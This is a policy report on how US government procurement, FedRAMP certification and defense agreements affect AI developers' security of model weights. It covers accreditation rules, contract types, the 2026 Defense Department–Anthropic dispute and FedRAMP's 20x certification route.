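# Government procurement and security authorization as levers on AI developers' security

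## What government security accreditation is and what protecting model weights requires

Government security accreditation is how a government decides whether a computer system, or the company that runs it, is safe enough to hold official information. In the United States, a company that sells an online service to a civilian agency usually goes through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. For military customers, the Defense Department uses impact levels, which grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they hold. AI developers encounter these schemes too because they sell access to their models as online services.

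Unlike most software vendors, a frontier AI developer holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A government that buys access to a model gains some influence over its developer's security. That influence may make the weights and training systems safer, or only the copy that serves government users, depending largely on what the accreditation rules are designed to protect.

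### How accreditation works

The US process is based on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) describes a seven-step cycle. An organization prepares, categorizes the system and its information, selects security controls, implements them, assesses whether they work, has a senior official authorize the system, and monitors it for as long as it runs.

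Categorization drives most of what follows. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), officials consider what would happen if outsiders read the information (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered or destroyed it (integrity), or if users could not reach it (availability). They rate the harm from each as low, moderate or high. Low means a limited adverse effect and moderate a serious one. High means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life or an organization that can no longer perform one of its primary functions. The result is a short expression:

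SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

In NIST's example, a police agency's most sensitive investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them for each objective, which is called the high water mark. In another example, a contracting office keeps sensitive bid information and routine administrative records on the same system. The bid information rates moderate for confidentiality and integrity, so the whole system rates moderate for both, even though the routine records rate low on all three objectives. The agency then gives the system a single overall impact level.

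That level determines which control baseline applies. A baseline is a predefined set of safeguards from SP 800-53, a large NIST catalog. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sets out three security baselines, one each for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. They cover matters such as who may log in, what the system records, how the organization screens its staff and how it guards its buildings. Federal information must have at least a minimum set of these controls, but the baseline is a starting point that an agency can tailor to its mission and threats. A community with special needs can also write an overlay, which adds to or changes the baseline for a particular use.

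Next an assessor checks the vendor's system. FedRAMP divides this work into verification, which means checking whether the vendor built what it documented, and validation, which means checking whether the system produces the intended result. Assessors must examine the running service for both, using configuration data, event records, tests and interviews with engineers, because documents alone cannot prove that a safeguard exists.

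No assessment removes all risk, so the cycle ends with a named official deciding whether to accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. If the official accepts it, they sign an authorization to operate, which they can withdraw based on what later monitoring finds.

### Who does what in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, created FedRAMP in 2011, and Congress wrote the program into law in 2022. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), a memorandum from OMB's director, replaced the original policy and still governs the program. That memorandum and FedRAMP's 2026 rules divide the work as follows.

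| Body | Its part |
|---|---|
| OMB | Sets government-wide policy, including which cloud services fall under FedRAMP |
| NIST | Writes the standards, the control catalog and the baselines |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Houses and funds the FedRAMP office, which certifies cloud services |
| FedRAMP Board | Up to seven officials, including at least one each from GSA, Homeland Security and the Defense Department; sets requirements but does not approve individual vendors |
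| Defense Department | Authorizes cloud services for its own workloads, by impact level |
| Buying agency | Categorizes its own information, decides whether its use falls under FedRAMP, and authorizes its own system |
| Independent assessor | Tests the vendor's claims; the vendor hires it, and FedRAMP must recognize it |

FedRAMP Certification means that a service has completed the program's process. The program now uses this term partly because many people inside and outside government took a "FedRAMP authorization" to be a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole government, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Each agency must still complete its own authorization to operate for the system in which it uses the service, under FedRAMP's rules for agencies (FedRAMP, 2026). But by law the agency must presume that the existing assessment is adequate, unless it can show a need for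 more or finds the evidence seriously deficient.

FedRAMP grades certifications from Class A to Class D by how much evidence the vendor has committed to give its government customers, not by how secure the service is. According to FedRAMP, some vendors with excellent security programs pay only for Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

NIST's categorization standard does not cover classified information or national security systems. The interagency Committee on National Security Systems issues separate policy and instructions for them.

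### What model weights are and where the copies sit

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts or acts well. They contain nearly everything the developer paid for. In a study based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into such a model to reproduce it, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

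By stealing a model's weights, a state can replace a long, expensive research program with an intelligence operation. A developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts on its own service, but it can do none of this for a copy running on a foreign government's machines. If the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons work, the theft endangers people well beyond the company. The loss is also permanent. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

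Copies of a model's weights exist in several places over its life. During training, thousands of chips in a cluster hold the weights in memory and update them. The cluster periodically saves copies, called checkpoints, to storage so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers load copies onto other machines to refine the model, test it or study how it works. Once the model is ready for sale, the developer puts it on servers in its own or a cloud company's data centers, which run it for commercial customers. Government users may use those same servers, or the developer may install a separate copy in a part of the cloud reserved for government or on a classified network.

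An attacker needs only one usable copy of a model's weights. If the government's copy is well defended and a research machine with the same weights is not, the attacker will target the research machine, and the money spent defending the government's copy will do little to protect the weights. Protecting weights therefore requires securing every place that holds them, including the people and software with access to each.

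The size of frontier models' weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, which makes copying them slow and conspicuous. Sending one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. RAND also pointed out that most people who use the weights do not need to read them freely. A developer can put them behind an interface that lets staff run the model but not copy it. But customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply cut the servers off from the network. The developer may also have to plan for a foreign intelligence service running a high-priority operation, a threat that companies rarely discuss in public. RAND grades protection from SL1 to SL5 according to the strongest attacker it should stop.

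None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published. Once anyone can download them, guarding a particular copy achieves nothing.

### Whose asset the rules protect

Accreditation developed to address a different concern. An agency that hands its information to a company loses direct control of it and wants assurance that the company will protect it. Young described the program's goal as keeping federal information and systems protected even when the agency does not fully control them. The definitions follow from that goal. FedRAMP (2026) defines "federal customer data" to cover what an agency or its authorized users supply to a service, and within FedRAMP the term refers only to data that agencies own. An incident is reportable under FedRAMP when it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of that data.

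Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model from a developer's research cluster, which has never held a federal record. Under the wording of that definition, the developer would have no incident to report to FedRAMP, even if the theft were the worst loss in its history. It might have one if the thief came in through the service that agencies use, since an intruder there may be able to reach agency data. Other laws or a particular contract could also require a report.

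Whether a service needs FedRAMP accreditation depends on how an agency uses it, and only the agency can decide whether that use is in scope. The use is out of scope if staff put only public or non-sensitive information into a public chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. An AI coding assistant is in scope when it works on an agency's private code but not when it works on public code, although the model's weights are equally valuable to a thief in both cases.

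Even where the weights sit inside an accredited system, the method for categorizing systems fits them badly. NIST's 2004 standard requires "system information", such as password files and encryption keys, to be protected at a level that matches the most sensitive user information on the system. It also assumes that the ratings of the information already capture the worst harm that could come from the system as a whole, which spares officials from rating the programs separately. This shortcut is reasonable for a payroll database but can fail badly for a frontier model. A model that handles only routine administrative text could end up in a low-impact system, even though the theft of its weights might do grave harm to the country.

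The standard leaves some room for judgment. In one of its examples, the managers of a power plant that serves a military installation raise their control system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate because disclosing system-level information could do damage. Officials must also apply the definitions of harm in the context of "the overall national interest". An agency could use the same reasoning to give a system a higher rating because it contains model weights. But the agency would have to choose to do this, and it might not, because much of the loss from a theft would fall on others.

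Strong login checks, good logs and quick fixes for software flaws help protect both an agency's email and a model's weights from theft. But accreditation applies only to the systems it covers, and controls chosen to protect moderately sensitive data may not stop the attackers who want the weights.

### Three ways a purchase could still help

Most obviously, the government could make it a condition of sale that the developer protect its weights to a stated standard wherever it keeps them, including in places where no agency data goes. FedRAMP's purpose does not supply this duty, so someone would have to write it into a contract, a regulation or an overlay. The presumption of adequacy complicates this for a single agency. Under the 2026 rules, an agency may not demand further information or materials from a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need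 and notifies FedRAMP. However, FedRAMP recognizes that individual contracts can oblige a vendor to protect additional data. Buyers' contracts can show whether they have asked for protection of the weights.

A government purchase could also improve the protection of model weights without mentioning them. If agencies and commercial customers use the same servers, whatever the developer does to satisfy the government protects the commercial copy too. Young made this an explicit aim, writing that FedRAMP should not push vendors to build separate products for government and that the improvements vendors make for it should flow into their core services, "benefiting all customers". In the copy of the memorandum that FedRAMP publishes, GSA also had a year to plan how to move agencies away from government-only cloud infrastructure. Under a new administration, FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* still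 lists the aim among the program's strategic goals. However, an AI developer that sets up a separate government service gets a well-defended copy there and may change nothing elsewhere. Even when government and commercial customers share servers, the security requirements don't automatically extend to the developer's training cluster or research machines.

Finally, a government standard can affect security far beyond government sales. Banks, hospitals or allied governments might come to ask for the same certificate, or a developer might find it cheaper to run the whole company under one set of rules than to maintain two. Some parts of the standard may not spread, though. According to FedRAMP, vendors in its upper classes give agencies monitoring information that they would typically never share with private customers, which suggests that at least this practice stays limited to government.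 And if other customers adopt rules designed to protect customer data, their own data will be better protected, but model weights will benefit only where they sit on the same systems.

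## Finding out which security rules an AI contract carries

The kind of agreement an AI developer signs with the government determines which procurement clauses bind the company. Whether the service needs FedRAMP certification or a defense authorization depends on what the agency does with the model, regardless of how the agency pays for it. Anyone who wants to know whether a purchase protects model weights has to check both the agreement and the use. For the best-known AI purchases since 2025, information about the certification or authorization is usually easier to find than information about the clauses.

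### How the type of agreement decides the clauses

Most federal purchases are procurement contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for buying. The Defense Department adds its own supplement. Both contain standard clauses and rules for when the official who signs for the government must include each one. If you know the buyer, the type of contract and roughly what it covers, you can predict most of the security clauses without seeing the text. Some defense cybersecurity clauses are left out of purchases of only off-the-shelf commercial items.

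A schedule order is one form of procurement contract. GSA negotiates a standing contract with a vendor, and any agency can then place orders against it. The standing contract's clauses apply to those orders, and the agency can add its own terms.

No standard security clause applies automatically to an other transaction agreement. Congress lets the Defense Department use these agreements to pay for prototypes outside the procurement regulations, partly to attract companies that don't want to take on those regulations. The department and the company negotiate the terms and can copy in a standard clause, rewrite it or leave it out, so the only way to know which security rules the company must follow is to read the agreement.

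An agency can also buy the same subscription the developer sells to everyone. The purchase is still a federal contract, but most of its terms come from the developer's ordinary terms of service.

In a resale, a cloud provider or defense contractor holds the government contract, and the developer supplies the model to that company. The contract's clauses bind the company that signed it. Some clauses require that company to pass the same duties on to subcontractors, typically those that will handle protected information. The developer's duties are then set out in a private agreement between two businesses.

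Claude, Anthropic's model, reached the military this way before Anthropic had its own defense contract. Anthropic has described deployments on classified networks through the software company Palantir and on infrastructure from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has delivered a model for defense use, it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Duties that come with holding government information would therefore fall mainly on the host, whose safeguards cover only the copy of the weights on its own machines.

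### The defense awards of 2025

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads its adoption of AI, gave OpenAI an award worth up to $200 million in June 2025 and matching awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025).

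Public descriptions of the awards differ on what kind of agreement they are. Anthropic called its award a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. The Defense Department's notice for OpenAI, which the contract-tracking service HigherGov reproduces, also describes a prototype other transaction agreement. But *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) called Google's award a contract, and Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, a term usually used for procurement contracts. These descriptions confirm an other transaction agreement only for Anthropic and OpenAI, but all four awards are probably of that type, since one office made them at the same ceiling for much the same purpose.

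The award number also shows the type of agreement. In the Defense Department's numbering, the character after the two-digit fiscal year is a 9 for an other transaction and a letter, such as C or D, for an ordinary contract. OpenAI's award number, HQ0883-25-9-0012, has a 9 there. So does the number for OpenAI's later agreement with US Cyber Command, an agreement HigherGov (2025) lists at $3.5 million.

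Award notices give the parties, price, purpose and dates, but they do not reproduce the contract's clauses, including any on security. An outsider cannot tell from them whether the Defense Department asked any of the four companies to secure their training clusters or report a theft of model weights. Anyone can request the text of an agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, but companies can ask the government to withhold commercially sensitive parts.

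One term that did become public binds the buyer. OpenAI said its agreement requires the Defense Department to follow OpenAI's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

### OneGov and the one-dollar price

For civilian agencies, GSA negotiates government-wide discounts with technology companies under a program called OneGov. In August 2025 it announced that agencies could order ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 per agency through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's main set of standing contracts (GSA, 2025). Google and Anthropic signed OneGov agreements around the same time. xAI had joined the schedule in July, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). The program is still growing. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with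 a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes an October deal with discounts that run to September 2028.

Agencies order through the schedule, so the vendor's standard federal clauses apply even to a $1 order, except those that apply only above a certain value.

But a place on the schedule is not a security approval. Soon after the first OneGov deals, GSA opened a priority route through FedRAMP for conversational AI. MeriTalk reported that, to qualify, a service already had to be on the schedule and be able to meet the FedRAMP 20x pilot's requirements within two months. In December, GSA still expected the first three authorizations from that route, all at the Low level, in January 2026 (*AI in Action*, 2025). Agencies could therefore order a discounted chatbot about five months before the first of those approvals was due. Some models had been authorized through other routes. Claude, for example,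 had held FedRAMP High authorization since June 2025, along with approval for defense workloads at IL4 and IL5.

### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. The eight companies agreed to deploy their AI "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

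Vincent's account doesn't give the type of agreement or any security clauses. The companies listed include both model developers and cloud companies, so the arrangements may well differ between them. A classified network's strict rules protect any copy of the weights stored on it. But without the text of the agreements, outsiders can't tell whether the companies also took on security duties for the systems where they train the models.

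The table sets each kind of purchase against the duties that come with it.

| Vehicle | Example | Where the security duties come from | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype other transaction agreement | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Negotiation; standard clauses apply only if the parties write them in. Systems that hold defense data still need authorization | Parties, ceiling, purpose and dates, but not the clauses |
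| GSA schedule order | ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency | Standard clauses in the schedule contract, plus anything the agency adds; FedRAMP if the use is in scope | GSA's standard clauses; seldom an agency's additions |
| Commercial subscription | An agency on a developer's ordinary business plan | Mostly the developer's own terms; FedRAMP if the use is in scope | The developer's published terms |
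| Resale through a cloud provider or defense contractor | Claude through Palantir and AWS | The reseller's government contract; the developer owes what the reseller passes on | Seldom the agreement between the two companies |
| Classified-network agreement | Eight companies, May 2026 | The rules for the classified network; other duties undisclosed | Company names and the phrase on lawful use |

No standard duty in these rows applies to the weights wherever the developer keeps them. Such a duty could exist in the unpublished text of a negotiated agreement. Congress evidently does not assume that one does, since Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act tells the Defense Department to develop security requirements for AI contractors. An October 2026 Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would go further on reporting. It would make large AI contractors tell the Defense Department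 who has access to their weights and report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it, Vincent reported. The bill would apply to companies with defense AI deals worth $100 million or more. Its reach would depend heavily on how the government measures a deal's worth, because the announced ceilings are far larger than the sums the government has committed.

### What the contracts are worth to the developers

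A government that wants more from a developer than the standard clauses provide has to bargain for it, and the size of the contract is one measure of its bargaining power. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gave about $10 billion for OpenAI. If each company had received its whole $200 million in that one quarter, the shares would be:

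Anthropic: $200 million ÷ $17,000 million = 1.2%

OpenAI: $200 million ÷ $10,000 million = 2.0%

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements each run for two years, including an extension to OpenAI's. Spread evenly over those eight quarters, each agreement's $200 million ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter, which is 0.15% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue and 0.25% of OpenAI's.

Even this probably overstates the money involved. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Defense Department legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. When the agreement's end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027, its potential value in HigherGov's record rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. That record may not include everything the department has ordered. If it does, the agreement is worth about 0.02% of OpenAI's current quarterly revenue.

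The government's financial weight has also shrunk quickly. When OpenAI won the award, its annualized revenue was $10 billion, so the $200 million ceiling equaled 2% of a year's revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the ceiling equaled 2% of one quarter's revenue.

Companies plainly want government business for reasons besides revenue, since OpenAI was willing to sell ChatGPT for $1. Large corporate customers often treat sensitive public-sector work as a sign that a supplier is reliable, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A government could use companies' interest in its business to ask for better security. However, the clearest evidence of how much a developer will concede comes from a dispute that wasn't about security.

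### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

The dispute concerned what the military could do with Claude, not how well Anthropic protects its systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Department had already granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had identified no supply chain risk before March 2026.

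Anthropic's terms for defense users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general-purpose AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to replace these terms with "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every defense contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

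On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Defense Department's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing.

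The department argues that elected leaders and the officials under them decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier that can forbid a lawful use has a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, so the department has to trust whoever builds them. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. It later claimed only that a future version might arrive with hidden changes.

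Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The company's limits existed only in writing, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before use. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help move the work to another vendor. It believed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the disagreement.

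The courts have split. In August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and unlawfully denied it a hearing. It also found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that the ban on all business between Anthropic and defense contractors had no legal authority. The court pointed to an email in which Michael told Anthropic, the day after the designation became final, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

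In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department in its review of the § 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the officials considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. CCIA, a tech industry association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about where they stand.

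On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that the company argued the decision exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing the department's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

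Meanwhile, the department moved its work elsewhere. In March it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, slightly past that deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, a military data platform that Palantir supplies, had moved months earlier. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it.

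### What the dispute suggests about bargaining for security

The contract itself gave the department little leverage over Anthropic, which risked up to $200 million rather than give up two restrictions. Exclusion was a much larger threat. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defense contractors and other customers might also leave. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's ceiling. But much of that pressure came from the ban on doing business with defense contractors, for which the court found no legal basis.

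The government's need for the technology weakened its position too. In April, while the dispute was in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency was starting to use it. The department's position improved once it had other suppliers. Eight companies had accepted its wording on lawful use by May, and most of the classified work had been moved off Claude by September.

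A demand to protect model weights would probably meet less resistance than the demand over permitted uses. Anthropic regarded its two limits as part of the reason the company exists, whereas every developer that keeps its weights private already has an interest in preventing their theft. The obstacle would be cost, since a developer is unlikely to rebuild its training systems for a customer that provides a fraction of 1% of its revenue. It might do so if every large government buyer asked for the same thing. The department got eight companies at once to accept one term on permitted uses, and it could try the same with a term on weight security.

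## Taking a commercial AI service through FedRAMP

An AI developer can negotiate the terms of a defense prototype agreement, but not FedRAMP's rules, which are the same for every vendor seeking the same kind of certification. FedRAMP currently has two routes to certification. The older route, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalog. A newer route, 20x, will replace Rev5.

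### How 20x differs from the older route

A vendor on the Rev5 route normally needs a federal agency to sponsor it, and some vendors have struggled to find one. The vendor writes a System Security Plan, a long document explaining how the service meets each control in its baseline. An independent assessor then checks the controls one at a time. Schellman, a firm that carries out these assessments, writes in *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026) that the rules specified exactly how to interview staff, run tests and examine records for each control. FedRAMP explains that the sponsoring agency usually relies on the assessor to oversee the work and recommend a decision.

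A 20x vendor applies without a sponsor. It works from Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of the results a secure service should achieve, instead of several hundred controls. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46. The vendor chooses how to achieve each result and must show, largely through automated checks, that its method works.

FedRAMP ran pilots of this before making it final. The first, at the Low level in mid-2025, drew 26 complete submissions, but demand was higher than expected and FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of them during the pilot, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The second, at the Moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to Knox Systems (2026), which sells FedRAMP services. The final rules came out in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set August 3 as the opening date for Class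 A applications and August 31 for Classes B and C.

| | Rev5 | 20x, Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A federal agency, with temporary exceptions | None |
| What the assessor judges | Each control in the baseline | Each indicator, plus FedRAMP's general rules |
| Main document | System Security Plan; a Security Decision Record from January 2027 | Security Decision Record |
| Typical evidence | Written descriptions, interviews, tests and records | Automated checks, with live review of code and settings |
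| New applications | Until June 11, 2027 | Open since August 31, 2026 |

Existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028, so agencies will use services from both routes for some time.

### From choosing a class to continuing monitoring

The vendor first chooses a class. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) describes Class B as suited to light or small-scale services that agencies may not depend on for essential work, and Class C as suited to common business services that a whole agency might use. A general-purpose AI assistant for all of an agency's staff fits Class C. Class D under 20x is still at the pilot stage.

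Class A is the entry level. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules, a Class A vendor can rely on a recent report from another scheme, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor tests a company's controls over a period of months. The vendor may apply without having a FedRAMP-recognized assessor check its package, and has to address only seven of the 46 indicators. Those seven don't include the indicator on limiting each person's access to what they need. A buyer can therefore conclude little from a claim that an AI service is "FedRAMP certified" without knowing the class.

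Before applying, the vendor must be listed in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalog, and assemble a certification package. The package must include an overview of the service, evidence for each relevant rule and indicator, and a real or sample copy of the report that agencies will receive once the service is running (FedRAMP, 2026).

Most of the evidence goes into the Security Decision Record. For each indicator, the vendor describes its measures and shows that they suit the indicator and that they work. A Class C vendor needs at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires daily measurements for the past year, where the vendor has them. The vendor must supply the record in both prose and JSON, a format that software can read. Schellman found that producing the JSON was slowing vendors more than anything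 else.

A vendor that has no measures for an indicator can instead explain why and describe the resulting risk to customers. Agencies can at least see the gap and decide whether to accept the risk.

Next, an independent assessor examines the working service, including its code where appropriate. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor writes up its findings, including failures and disputes, and the vendor must put them in the package without changing their meaning.

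The vendor must then submit the application itself. The package must describe the service based on a check the vendor made within the previous seven days, and the assessment must be less than three months old. If it is older but no more than nine months old, an assessor need review only what has changed since. FedRAMP reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service.

Each agency then issues its own authorization to operate, looking mostly at its own use of the service: which employees get accounts, what the agency logs and how it trains users.

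After certification, vendors must send quarterly reports and notify customers of significant changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). An assessor must also examine every indicator at least once a year. AI developers are likely to use the change notification process often because they frequently release new models and features.

### What three indicators require in practice

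One indicator requires the vendor to persistently review its machines to make sure they limit incoming and outgoing network traffic. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the vendor first shows the assessor that blocking rules are in place, preferably by letting the assessor watch the settings reach the live system from the vendor's master copy. It then shows that the rules work, for example with figures on how much traffic they block. An automated check might compare the live settings with the approved ones every hour, and another might attempt a forbidden connection and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

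Another indicator covers least privilege, meaning each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. The vendor could show a current list of who can read each storage area and test whether an ordinary account can open a restricted one. For this indicator, AWS recommends its own tool, which finds unused permissions so the vendor can remove them.

A third indicator concerns secrets, such as the digital keys that programs use to prove their identity. The vendor must use automation to manage, protect and regularly replace them. It could satisfy an assessor with a report listing every key's age and a test showing that a replaced key no longer works.

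All three measures would help protect model weights on any server inside the certified service. Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to send out terabytes of data. Least privilege reduces the number of accounts an attacker could use to read the weights, and replacing keys shortens the time a stolen key stays useful. But none of the 46 indicators mentions weights or specifies what kind of attacker a measure must stop. If the assessor accepted both approaches as appropriate, one vendor could meet the network indicator by allowing traffic to a handful of approved addresses, and another could meet it with a much looser list.

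### The priority track for AI services

FedRAMP's priority track for AI chat services began with a request on August 12, 2025, from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior federal technology officials. FedRAMP opened the track six days later. FedRAMP (2025) listed five criteria, all of which a service has to meet:

- It has the features a large organization needs, including single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access according to a person's role, and real-time analytics.
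- It guarantees data separation and protection.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the Chief Information Officers Council specifically recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
- It can meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

Companies on the track got extra help from FedRAMP before and after authorization and could submit outside the normal window. FedRAMP (2025) announced that it would act as the independent assessor for the first three AI services, a job that a private firm usually does and that FedRAMP had never done before. It also planned to meet with agency officials to explain the results. GSA's deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, said the 20x process would cut authorization from months to a few weeks. GSA acknowledged that the focus on new authorizations would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other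 projects.

### What the data-separation criterion protects

The data-separation criterion comes closest of the five to protecting a model. Its full wording adds that "any model information from training on customer data will not leave the customer environment" unless the customer authorizes it.

Suppose an agency lets a developer further train a copy of its model on ten years of benefit decisions. The new weights may contain traces of those files, which someone might be able to extract by asking the model the right questions. If the developer used the same weights to serve other customers, it could expose the agency's records to them. The criterion prevents this by keeping whatever the model learned from the files inside the agency's environment.

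The developer trained the base model before the agency became a customer, without using the agency's files. The base model's weights are therefore not "model information from training on customer data", and the criterion doesn't restrict where the developer keeps them or who can copy them. The agency's retrained copy may be nearly identical to the base model, so protecting that copy does protect something valuable, but the developer still chooses how to secure the original.

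The agency can also waive the restriction. A waiver makes sense when the duty is owed to a customer whose data is at stake, but it would make little sense in a rule meant to keep a model away from foreign intelligence services. A developer that never trains on customer data satisfies this part of the criterion without doing anything to secure its weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* promises no training on customer data for the company's certified products.

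### OpenAI and Perplexity

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list in September 2025. The company planned to finish a Low authorization by early November, but a government shutdown that began on October 1 kept FedRAMP from meeting vendors for about six weeks. FedRAMP's Marketplace entry gives January 9, 2026 as OpenAI's certification date, which is probably the date of the Low authorization. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which agencies can use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

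OpenAI's product for agencies differs slightly from its commercial one. Agencies must send API requests to a separate government address, and OpenAI applies extra access restrictions. The web version of ChatGPT offers only its basic chat mode and searches stored web pages instead of the live web. But the main GPT models are the same ones OpenAI sells commercially. The separate address doesn't show whether government and commercial requests run on the same servers.

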